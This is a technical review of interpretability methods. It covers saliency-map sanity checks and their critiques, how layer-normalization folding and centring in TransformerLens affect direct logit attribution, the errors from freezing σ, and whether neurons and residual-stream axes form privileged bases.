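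Two other methods failed in the longer paper, and absolute values did not contribute to either failure. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes backwards through a ReLU. Guided GradCAM multiplies the result by a coarser map from GradCAM, a method that weights the features in the last convolutional layer by their effect on the class. Neither map changed on any network or dataset, however many layers had random weights. For a hand X-ray, Guided Backprop gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate a child's age and for the same network with completely random weights. Guided Backprop discards negative values during the calculation, so researchers cannot recover them from the finished map, whereas the raw scores from integrated gradients still contain their signs.

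Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. A linear model shows why the gradient does better than integrated gradients in a visual comparison. Its gradient is the list of weights, so random weights produce white noise. Integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies each weight by the pixel's brightness, which turns random weights into a noisy version of the input image.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much the brightness factor contributes. They computed integrated gradients for Inception with and without the factor, and compared each version's maps before and after randomizing layers. They used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the average, spread and pattern of small patches. Similarity without the factor was almost half of that with it. Spearman's correlation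 was close to zero for both versions once the last layer was random, so whether the full method passed the sanity check depended on the measure.

The result was different for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied the same test to BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive from negative film reviews, and the maps changed quickly with or without the factor. A word's score is the sum of the scores of all the entries in its vector. Positive and negative entries cancel in that sum, which leaves little of the input's own pattern. They recommend computing a map with and without the factor to see how much of it comes from the factor.

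### Dividing by the maximum

Adebayo and colleagues also scaled the maps to lie between −1 and 1 before comparing them. The usual method is to divide every score by the largest absolute score in the map. Dividing by a positive number does not change the ranks, so Spearman's correlation stays the same. The scaling does affect the picture and any measure that uses the scores themselves, such as the average squared difference between two maps.

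Dividing a saliency map by its maximum makes every score depend on a single pixel. Suppose 99 pixels in a 100-pixel map score 1 and the other scores 2. Dividing by the maximum turns the 99 scores into 0.5. If the other pixel scores 10 instead, those 99 scores become 0.1, and the two maps seem to differ everywhere. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that having more pixels does not fix this. The maximum of normally distributed scores keeps rising as the sample grows, while the average settles down.

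They divide by the root mean square instead:

score / √(average of all squared scores).

In the example, the ordinary scores then become 0.99 and 0.71, a much smaller change than from 0.5 to 0.1. Binder and colleagues chose this normalization over the standard deviation, which measures distance from the average score, because zero means "no contribution" in these maps. They accept normalizing by the maximum for display, where colours need a fixed range.

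Either kind of scaling hides how large the original scores were. A map whose largest score is 5 looks as vivid as one whose largest score is 0.01 after each is divided by its maximum. Sundararajan and Taly noticed that this matters for the weight randomization test. The scores of integrated gradients add up to the difference between the logit for the image and the logit for the baseline, and that sum approached zero as they randomized the network. They had stretched each picture to the full range of brightness, which hid the change, so they printed the sums underneath. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged that scaling can fail to preserve this sum, but argued that it would not change how people perceive the pictures.

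### Disagreement about what the test can decide

After the longer paper appeared, the debate moved from integrated gradients to Guided Backprop and to whether failing the test is a good reason to reject a method.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attribute the similarity between maps from trained and random networks to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. The map for a random network may highlight it too, because the image contains nothing else to respond to. The two maps would then agree even if the method depended fully on the weights. To test whether the images or the method caused the agreement, they built tasks in which the correct map should differ from the map for a random network. In one task, they placed two photographs together, such as an espresso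 and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from a particular group of classes. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso when applied to the trained network, but both objects when applied to a random one.

This refutes the general claim that Guided Backprop is independent of the model. But the evidence is a set of example pictures, and it does not help someone whose map of an ordinary X-ray looks the same for trained and random weights. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map for debugging a model must depend on the model.

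Results also vary between studies for methods that originally passed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, plain gradient maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) reports that gradient maps did not degrade significantly under the same procedure, while GradCAM maps did.

Binder and colleagues object to the test for a different reason, that it rewards noise. A method that ignored the network and gave every pixel a fresh random score would produce unrelated maps each time and so get the best possible result. They prove this for SSIM, Spearman's correlation and the mean squared difference, assuming that the maps (or their ranks) do not vary in opposite directions. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

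They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, so the patch should score low both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of inputs to a neuron is at least 10 times as strong as another group of the same size, then with random weights the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. In networks with skip connections, which pass a layer's input on unchanged, randomizing one layer may barely alter the output. The logits of a ResNet-34 before and after such a change were still clearly correlated.

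Binder and colleagues ranked methods with an occlusion test. They replaced the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and measured how far the network's prediction fell. On the first 1,000 validation images of ImageNet, Guided Backprop beat the gradient and integrated gradients by a wide margin, as did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method several of these researchers had developed. The earlier failure still stands, because the two tests measure different things. A map that outlined the main object in every picture could do well under occlusion without depending much on the weights. Binder and colleagues also call occlusion an imperfect criterion, because blurred patches make the images unnatural.

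The claim that Guided Backprop is unfit for explaining models is therefore a *contested result*. The measurements on the standard tasks stand, but researchers disagree about what they imply. They disagree less about the test itself. Binder and colleagues recommend using it only to check whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the longer paper, made a similar point in 2018, saying that the test can identify bad explanations but cannot identify really good ones.

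A method can also be designed to pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies the product of gradient and input so that the map goes almost blank when any layer is random. This makes a random network easy to recognize, but it doesn't show that a trained network's map is correct.

### Revised tests and current practice

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Some of them had also worked on the paper by Binder and colleagues. One version randomizes the network from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, so that a method gains less from being noisy. With these changes, the scores of gradient-based methods got worse, and the largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and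 from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

The other version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts a map's scores, with their signs, into the bins of a histogram and computes the entropy ξ, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many bins. The result is the relative increase after randomizing the whole network:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

This avoids taking absolute values and choosing a maximum, but it still requires choosing the number of bins. Guided Backprop now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. No method was best on every task. Every method's maps changed to some degree when the weights became random, so every method passed if the test is treated as yes-or-no. The new version also has flaws. Hedström and colleagues included a control that assigns scores at random, and in some settings it ranked above GradCAM,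 SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

Recent papers have only partly addressed these criticisms. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) follows the 2018 procedure and reports an "absolute rank correlation", which could mean a correlation between absolute scores or the absolute value of a correlation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) states explicitly that it correlates absolute scores. It omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' work, but their proof about noise also covers Spearman's correlation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic and refers to its known shortcomings.

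Maps without negative scores can mislead even when nobody takes absolute values. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own map of important patches. After the researchers randomized all its weights, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963. But the rank correlation between the two maps' patch scores was negative, and their top tenths of patches overlapped by 10.9%, against 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps of positive numbers almost always have a high cosine similarity. For example, two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, because all their scores are close to 1.

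*FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. With the classifier layer randomized, the correlation fell to 0.39 for GradCAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81 after the next block was randomized and dropped to 0.32 after several more. The researchers call this a partial failure, attribute it to low-level image structure, and warn readers to consider it when judging how well SmoothGrad located the diseased spots. Binder and colleagues' analysis suggests the failure may be less serious, since strong activations in the untouched lower layers would preserve part of even a faithful map.

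## Folding and freezing layer normalization

Direct logit attribution is a quick way to score how much each part of a language model contributes to an output logit. The final residual stream is a sum that includes each attention head's output, so a researcher can estimate how much one head added to the logit of *Paris* by multiplying that head's output by the unembedding. However, the model normalizes the sum before unembedding it, and how the researcher accounts for this step affects the size of the attribution and sometimes its sign.

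### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

For a vector x, LayerNorm computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β, with σ = √(average of (x − μ)² + ε).

Here μ is the average of the entries of x, σ is their standard deviation, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the gain γ and the bias β, which are then the same for every text, while μ and σ depend on x. RMSNorm leaves out the centring and, in most models, the bias:

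RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(average of x² + ε).

Subtracting μ, multiplying by γ and adding β are linear operations, so researchers fold them into neighbouring weights without changing the model's outputs. As Apollo Research pointed out in a 2024 post, dividing by σ is the only nonlinear operation in LayerNorm. Doubling x also doubles σ, so the result stays the same, whereas a fixed matrix would double it. Researchers therefore often freeze σ at the value it had for a particular text. Freezing becomes an approximation when they ask what the model would do without one of its components.

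### Folding the gain and bias

Write x̂ for (x − μ)/σ. In the unembedding, each token has a vector u and sometimes a bias b, and its logit is

u · (γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (γ ⊙ u) · x̂ + (b + u · β).

On the right-hand side, the gain γ is part of the token's vector and β is part of its bias. One can therefore replace b with b + u · β and then u with γ ⊙ u, set γ to 1 and β to 0, and get the same logit for every text. The bias has to be replaced first because its formula uses the old u. The same folding works for W_Q, W_K, W_V and the input weights of the MLP, each with the gain and bias of the normalization in front of it.

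An analyst who uses the original u and forgets the gain can get the wrong sign. Suppose a head adds (1, −1, 0) to the residual stream, the token's vector is (2, 1, 0) and the gain is (1, 3, 1). Without the gain, the attribution is 2 − 1 = +1, so the head appears to raise the token's logit. With the gain, the head's output becomes (1, −3, 0) and the attribution is 2 − 3 = −1, so the head actually lowers the logit. Folding gives the same result, because it changes the token's vector to (2, 3, 0), whose dot product with (1, −1, 0) is also −1. The model also divides by σ, but σ is positive, so this changes only the size of the attribution.

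Forgetting the gain also affects comparisons between weights. For example, if a neuron has input weights (2, 1, 0) and output weights (1, −1, 0), their cosine is 0.32, so the neuron seems to reinforce the direction it responds to. After folding, the input weights are (2, 3, 0) and the cosine is −0.20, so the neuron seems to weaken that direction. The folded weights are the better guide because the neuron applies them to x̂. Anyone who sorts neurons by such cosines, as Gerstner and Schütze did, has to decide whether to fold first.

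Folding does not change the residual stream, so its norms and cosines stay the same. The normalization's output does change, because it is no longer scaled by γ or shifted by β.

Folding the final gain takes extra care in models like GPT-2, which use one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits. Multiplying that matrix by the gain would also change every token's starting vector. For this reason, when Apollo Research released a version of GPT-2 without layer normalization in the standard file format, it left the final gain and bias in a separate step. Storing two copies of the matrix, one for each use, solves the problem.

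### Centring the weights

TransformerLens is an open-source library that many interpretability researchers use to load models and record their activations. Its manual page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes folding and several other steps.

The simplest one applies to weights that read from the residual stream. The entries of x̂ add up to zero, so adding the same number to every entry of u leaves u · x̂ unchanged. The library subtracts the mean of each folded vector from its entries, so that they average zero. In the example, (2, 3, 0) becomes (0.33, 1.33, −1.67), and its dot product with (1, −1, 0) is still −1.

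Centring the writing weights changes the residual stream by subtracting the average from each head's and MLP's output. LayerNorm subtracts the average from every vector it receives, so doing this in advance doesn't affect anything later in the model. Once every component's output is centred, all vectors in the residual stream average zero, and LayerNorm's subtraction has no effect.

Centring can greatly change measurements of the residual stream. Suppose two texts produce the vectors (4, 2, 3) and (3, 4, 2). Each has a norm of 5.39, and their cosine is 0.90. Centring turns them into (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), each with a norm of 1.41, and their cosine becomes −0.50. The texts now look partly opposed instead of nearly identical, although the model gives the same probabilities. A norm or cosine from the residual stream therefore means little unless the report records which weights produced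 it.

Centring is not valid for RMSNorm, which never subtracts the average. For example, centring (4, 2, 3) gives (1, −1, 0). With all gains equal to 1, RMSNorm turns the original vector into (1.29, 0.64, 0.96) and the centred one into (1.22, −1.22, 0), so centring would change what the later layers receive.

Centring the unembedding subtracts the average of all the tokens' vectors from each one. This shifts all the logits by the same amount, so the softmax output stays the same, but the attribution to a single logit changes. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and a head contributes −1 to *Paris*, −4 to *Rome* and −4 to *the*. The average is −3, so after centring the contributions are +2, −1 and −1. The head seems to lower *Paris* before centring and to raise it afterwards. The difference between its contributions to *Paris* and *Rome* is 3 in both cases.

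The centred figure is usually easier to read because it leaves out anything a head adds to every logit. But it compares *Paris* with the average token, and most tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 are not plausible continuations. A head that contributes +2 to *Paris*, +5 to *Rome* and −7 to *the* has a positive centred attribution for *Paris*, even though it raises *Rome* more. Subtracting the head's contribution to a named rival token from its contribution to *Paris* also removes anything added to every logit, and it compares *Paris* with a plausible alternative.

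The library also moves the contributions of the attention heads' value biases into a single bias for the layer. In many models, each head adds a fixed bias to the values it passes on. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so this bias contributes the same vector to the head's output for every text. Moving these vectors doesn't change the layer's total output, but it changes the individual heads' outputs, and even their attributions to logit differences. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit difference through the text it reads and 0.3 through its value bias, its attribution is 0.8 before the move and 0.5 after it.

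| Step | Logits | Norms and cosines in the residual stream | Head's attribution to one logit | Head's attribution to a logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold gain and bias | same | same | same, if the analyst applied the gain before | same, if the analyst applied the gain before |
| Centre reading weights | same | same | same, if the analyst centred the head's output before | same, if the analyst centred the head's output before |
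| Centre writing weights (LayerNorm only) | same | change | same | same |
| Centre the unembedding | all shift equally | same | changes | same |
| Move value biases | same | same between layers | changes | changes |

In exact arithmetic, none of these steps changes the token probabilities. The TransformerLens source code, listed in *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*, includes warnings for cases where a step is invalid or unsupported. It skips centring the writing weights for models with RMSNorm, and it does not fold layer normalization in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many separate MLPs. It also has a warning against processing weights at reduced numerical precision, where rounding errors are larger.

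The code also leaves the unembedding uncentred in models with a soft cap, a function that squeezes logits into a limited range. With the cap 30 · tanh(z/30), logits of 40 and 20 become 26.1 and 17.5, a difference of 8.6. If centring had first lowered both by 20, they would become 17.5 and 0, and the larger difference of 17.5 would change the probabilities.

### The new default in TransformerLens 3.0

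For years, the usual loading command in TransformerLens folded the normalization and centred the writing weights and the unembedding, so most users got processed weights by default. On 17 April 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new way to load models that keeps the raw weights as their developers published them. With this method, users who want the old processing must call `enable_compatibility_mode`. The old loading command still works in version 3, so two people with the same version can load "GPT-2" and get different weights. The TransformerLens migration guide describes the switch to raw weights as the biggest behavioural change and lists direct logit attribution among the analyses it affects.

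The TransformerLens documentation page *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* says that raw weights give "different (wrong) attributions", which is too strong as a general statement. Raw weights give the wrong attribution if the analyst multiplies a head's output by the unembedding and leaves out the gain, or forgets to subtract the output's average. An analyst who applies the whole normalization gets −1 in the example above with either raw or folded weights. The attribution to a single logit still differs if the unembedding is centred in only one of the two cases, but neither value is wrong. Value biases can also shift credit between a head and its layer.

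The warning does make sense for old code. A script that multiplies head outputs by the unembedding and divides by σ was correct with the old default, because the gain was already inside the unembedding. With the new loading command, the same script leaves the gain out and can return +1 instead of −1, with no error message. The change is a known hazard, but nobody appears to have traced a published mistake to it so far.

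The same page advises users to avoid compatibility mode if they need logits identical to the original model's, and gives folding as the reason. But folding changes the logits only by rounding error, and the page itself describes it as mathematically equivalent. The logits change because the mode also centres the unembedding, which users can switch off separately.

### Autoencoders and lenses on the wrong weights

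A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions, or features. It depends on receiving the kind of activations it was trained on. Suppose one feature has the activation relu(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 2), and the model produces the vector (4, 2, 3) for some text. The feature's activation is then 3 − 2 = 1. With centred writing weights, the same text produces (1, −1, 0), so the value inside the relu is −2 and the feature is off. Centring leaves the function computed by the language model unchanged, but the autoencoder's input no longer matches its training.

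*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the training guide for the widely used autoencoder library SAELens, advises that it is often best to turn off centring for the writing weights. The training configuration includes the options for loading the language model, so a later user can copy them.

Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs* page distributes autoencoders that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 Small, but its sample code may not match them. The code loads GPT-2 with the older TransformerLens default, which centres the writing weights, while OpenAI's instructions turn the centring off. The difference may be harmless, because an autoencoder that first subtracts each vector's average gives the same features either way. Neither set of instructions includes a measurement of the effect, so this too is a hazard rather than a known error.

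A mismatch in scale can change how many features turn on. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, a question about Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, the user ShayanShamsi took an autoencoder trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B and ran it on the chat version. An average of 68 features should have been active per token. Even counting only activations greater than 1, the user found 5,245 on the first token and between 56 and 155 on each of the others, mostly well above 68. A member of Google's team replied that this was expected, because the chat version has larger activations. If a feature turns on at 1, an activation of 0.8 leaves it off, but increasing that activation by half gives 1.2, which turns it on. The scale changed here because the model was different, but any change of scale, including one from weight processing, would have the same effect.

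A lens can cause the opposite error, applying the gain twice. A lens converts the residual stream at a middle layer into logits, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. A Tuned Lens tutorial loads GPT-2 with folding turned off because, according to a comment in the code, the lens applies the final normalization itself. If a lens applied the gain (1, 3, 1) and then used an unembedding that already contained it, the head from the earlier example would get an attribution of 2 − 9 = −7. The correct attribution is −1, and leaving the gain out gives +1.

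### Freezing the standard deviation

After folding, only the division by σ remains. For direct logit attribution, researchers record σ for the given text and use that number for every component. The attributions then add up exactly to the logit, apart from the bias, so this is a valid way to divide the logit among the components. The attributions do not correctly predict how the logit would change if a component were removed, because removing one changes σ.

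Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the frozen attribution with the true direct effect. They define the direct effect of a component c by subtracting it from the final residual stream r and normalizing again:

direct effect = LN(r) · W_U − LN(r − c) · W_U.

Here W_U is the unembedding. With folded weights and vectors that average zero, the direct effect on one token's logit is u · r/σ(r) − u · (r − c)/σ(r − c), and the frozen attribution is u · c/σ(r). Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

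frozen attribution − direct effect = u · (r − c) × [1/σ(r − c) − 1/σ(r)].

The error is large when the component makes up enough of the residual stream that removing it changes σ substantially, and the rest of the stream strongly affects the logit. For example, let the component be (0, 0, 2, −2), the rest of the stream (2, −2, 0, 0) and the token's vector (5, 0, 1, 0). The full stream is (2, −2, 2, −2), with σ = 2, and the logit is 12/2 = 6. Freezing σ attributes 1 to the component and 5 to the rest. Without the component, σ falls to 1.41 and the logit rises to 10/1.41 = 7.07, so the component's direct effect is 6 − 7.07 = −1.07. The two measures differ in sign because the component adds 1 to the logit but also raises σ, which lowers the rest's contribution from 7.07 to 5.

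To find out how large such errors are in practice, Baroni and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of the Pile, a large collection of texts. For every attention head, they computed the frozen attribution and the direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. Their measure of error is

average of |frozen attribution − direct effect| / average of |direct effect| × 100%.

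The result was 49.07%, with a 95% confidence interval from 29.92% to 66.10%. They also tested two fine-tuned models. The first kept its layer normalization and had an error of 57.85%. In the second, they had replaced every σ with a fixed number, and the error was 0%. The second error has to be 0% because the bracket in the error formula is zero when σ is constant. The first model serves as a control and rules out fine-tuning as the cause of the improvement.

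The formula behind the 49.07% error divides one average by another, so it gives most weight to large effects, and individual attributions can be off by more or less than half. It also does not count wrong signs. If two heads have direct effects of 10 and 0.5 and frozen attributions of 10 and −0.5, the error is only 9.5%, although one of the two signs is wrong. The 49.07% figure applies to single logits. For a logit difference, u is the difference between two tokens' vectors, so anything the two logits share also cancels out of the error, and the percentage could be quite different. The figure therefore does not show that a paper using frozen attributions to compare *Paris* with *Rome* is off by half.

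The models with exact attributions also differ somewhat from the originals. Baroni and colleagues removed the normalizations one at a time, briefly retraining the model after each. GPT-2 Small's final loss (the average prediction error) on the training corpus was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for the fine-tuned control. In the largest version, GPT-2 XL, a few unusual sequences raised the average loss on the unfiltered Pile to 130, although the median stayed close to the original's. Baroni and colleagues describe the internals as similar but not identical, and advise caution in using these models as stand-ins for the originals.

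Some neurons in the original models have most of their effect through σ. These "confidence neurons" sit in the last MLP, have large output weights and push all logits by about the same amount. If σ is frozen, this push cancels in the softmax, so attribution makes the neuron seem to have almost no effect on the probabilities. In the original model, the push increases the norm of the residual stream, which raises σ and brings the logits closer together, so the model becomes less confident. Baroni and colleagues identified three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium and replaced each one's activation with its average. This raised the loss in the original model and had no effect in the version without normalization.

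Removing layer normalization did not make attribution patching more accurate, though researchers had often blamed normalization for the method's errors. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this change for many activations at once by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations. On 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, the error averaged over layers was 0.026 larger in the model without normalization than in the fine-tuned control, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the model's other nonlinear parts cause most of the error.

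### When later heads erase earlier outputs

Direct logit attribution can mislead even if the analyst handles the normalization perfectly. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head whose output later heads mostly remove. They studied GELU-4L, a language model with four layers, and measured how much of a vector b is present in another vector a with the ratio

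(a · b) / (b · b).

The ratio is 1 if a contains all of b, 0 if it contains none and −1 if it contains b reversed. For one head in the first layer, L0H2, the ratio between the residual stream and the head's output stayed close to 1 until the third layer, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed 90.7% of its output in the median case. When Janiak and colleagues stopped these heads from reading L0H2's output, the ratio fell only to 0.91. The erasure therefore depends on the heads reading L0H2's output and isn't a coincidence of direction.

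They then wrote four prompts for which direct logit attribution wrongly credits L0H2. The model completes one of them, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", with *bottom*, whose logit is 1.07 higher than that of *top*. According to the attribution, L0H2 raises the logit of *bottom* relative to *top*. But the attribution hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with any of 300 unrelated texts. L0H2 raises *bottom* relative to *top* whatever the text is about, and later heads remove most of that effect. For four other heads with high attributions, the same replacement changed the result strongly, as expected if those heads use the prompt.

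Normalization does not cause most of this problem. Suppose L0H2 adds 3 to the difference between *bottom* and *top*, and the erasing heads subtract 2.7. Both attributions are correct as parts of a sum, and with a constant σ the direct effect of L0H2 would also be exactly 3. But removing L0H2 at the start changes the difference by only 0.3, because the later heads then have nothing to erase. The mistake is to read a direct effect as a total effect. Removing layer normalization, which brought the error to 0% in GPT-2 Small, would not prevent this mistake.

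Normalization adds a smaller kind of compensation. Removing a head can lower σ, which enlarges every remaining contribution. In the example with the four-entry vectors, σ fell from 2 to 1.41, so the remaining contributions grew by 41%. A commenter on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* notes that the final layer normalization contributes in this way to self-repair, in which a model compensates for a missing component. Removing a head and rerunning the model measures both kinds of compensation together. A second run with σ held fixed would separate them.

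Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and designed the four prompts to expose the problem, so their result does not overturn any published attribution. They recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching. Researchers still use direct logit attribution, and some check it against an intervention. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies direct logit attribution to a model that fills in grids of digits. The results suggested that certain heads lower the logits of digits already present in particular rows, columns or boxes. The researchers then replaced each head's output with its average. For a head that covers columns 4 to 6, this changed the suppression of such digits by 1.426 logits in those columns, compared with −0.170 in a control.

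## Choice of axes and labels

Direct logit attribution gives the same result in any set of axes, because rotating a head's output and the unembedding together leaves their dot product unchanged. A claim about one entry of the residual stream, such as "entry 138 tracks whether the text is French", does depend on the axes. Researchers also choose how to label their data. In 2022, researchers using one set of labels concluded that a network stored a game board in a nonlinear code, and a year later researchers using another set found a linear one.

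### Rotating the residual stream

A rotation R turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so RᵀR is the identity matrix. (Mirror images count as rotations here.) To replace every vector h in the residual stream by Rh without changing the network's outputs, one has to change every matrix that touches the stream:

- Matrices that write to it, including the table of starting vectors for tokens, change from W to RW.
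- Matrices that read from it, including the unembedding, change from W to WRᵀ.

If a rotation R replaces the hidden vector h with Rh, and each matrix W that multiplies h is replaced with WRᵀ, the result is unchanged because WRᵀRh = Wh. For example, let R have the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). It turns h = (2, 1) into (0.4, 2.2), so the second entry is now larger than the first. A neuron with input weights (1, 1) originally has the input 2 + 1 = 3. After the rotation its weights are (−0.2, 1.4), and its input is still −0.08 + 3.08 = 3.

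Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that neither the architecture nor training treats any set of axes differently from a rotated set. Whether rotating the axes and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's output exactly unchanged depends on its layer normalization.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that rotating a transformer's hidden vectors, and its weights to match, doesn't change its output if the model uses RMSNorm without a gain. RMSNorm divides a vector by a multiple of its length, and R doesn't change the length, so RMSNorm(Rh) = R · RMSNorm(h). This equality fails when the gains are unequal. With gains of (1, 3), and leaving out the division, which is the same in both cases, the neuron's reading is 2 + 3 = 5 before the rotation and −0.08 + 9.24 = 9.16 after it. Folding the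 gain into the neuron's weights first changes them to (1, 3). Rotating those gives (−1.8, 2.6), and the reading is 5 both before and after the rotation. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, also folds the gain into the neighbouring weights before rotating.

LayerNorm is harder because it subtracts the average. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Centring (2, 1) leaves a vector of length 0.71, while centring its rotated version (0.4, 2.2) leaves one of length 1.27. Even with the gain and bias folded, the only rotations that work without further changes are those that preserve or reverse the all-ones direction. Ashkboos and colleagues remove this restriction by folding the gain, centring the writing weights and replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm. The replacement is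 needed because the entries of a rotated vector no longer average zero, so a remaining LayerNorm would again subtract a nonzero average. After these steps, every rotation is exact apart from rounding.

Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the residual stream of Llama 2 70B onto its principal components, which left the model's function unchanged. They then deleted the least important components, which removed up to 25% of the parameters. This changed the function slightly, and the smaller model kept 99% of the original's performance on a set of test tasks.

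A claim about a direction still holds after a rotation if the researcher rotates the direction too, but a claim about entry 138 doesn't, because the rotation spreads the same information over many entries. Sweeney's scrambled models were a special case in which the axes only changed places and signs.

### Neurons have axes of their own

The same argument fails for the neurons inside an MLP, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons have inputs of 1 and −1, so that their activations are (1, 0). Applying R to the inputs gives (1.4, 0.2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A general rotation is therefore not allowed, because it changes what the layer computes. Rotating the residual stream doesn't cause this problem, because the rotation cancels before the activation function.

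MLP neurons therefore form a privileged basis. This gives researchers a reason to look at single neurons, but it does not guarantee that a single neuron responds to anything a person would recognize. Two groups tested whether single neurons in image classifiers do, and came to opposite conclusions.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images the network had not trained on and found those that most activated a single unit in a high layer. They then ranked images by the dot product of the layer's activations with a random direction. For handwritten digits, one unit's top images shared a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction's top images shared a loop at the lower left. Photographs in AlexNet, an early image classifier, gave similar results. They judged the images by eye and concluded that "the natural basis is not better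 than a random basis" for inspecting a layer.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a count. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset, and compared the region above the threshold with the region showing each concept:

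IoU = locations in both regions / locations in at least one of them.

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if their intersection over union (IoU) was above 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector. After a random rotation of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the score fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops. The network could still compute the same outputs, because the next layer can undo the rotation before using the activations.

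The two findings are compatible because a direction's top few images are weak evidence about its other responses. Suppose dogs occupy 1,000 locations in a dataset, and a unit and a random direction each exceed their thresholds at 1,000 locations. The ten strongest responses of both are to dogs, so someone who looks only at the top ten images would see dogs in both cases. If 400 of the unit's locations show dogs, its IoU is 400/1,600 = 0.25. If only 50 of the random direction's locations do, its IoU is 50/1,950 = 0.026, and it does not count as a detector.

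Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, found that the top images for one random combination of units consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both lost detectors. They retrained the upper layers to check that the rotated activations were still usable, and accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

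Szegedy and colleagues themselves warned that top images do not explain how a direction behaves on other inputs. Their observation stands, but the conclusion that single units are no better than random directions is closest to a *result that depends on a convention*, because it rests on looking only at the strongest responses. Bau and colleagues' count also depends on conventions. It leaves out directions that match a concept missing from their list, and it varies with the 0.04 threshold, although they report that changing the threshold did not alter how networks ranked. Their result doesn't show that random directions are meaningless, since these still gave about a fifth as many detectors.

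### Residual axes that stand out anyway

If nothing in the architecture favours particular axes of a residual stream with d entries, a feature should be spread over all of them, with each entry typically holding about 1/√d of the feature's size. But Tim Dettmers had found that certain entries in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 entries exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point.

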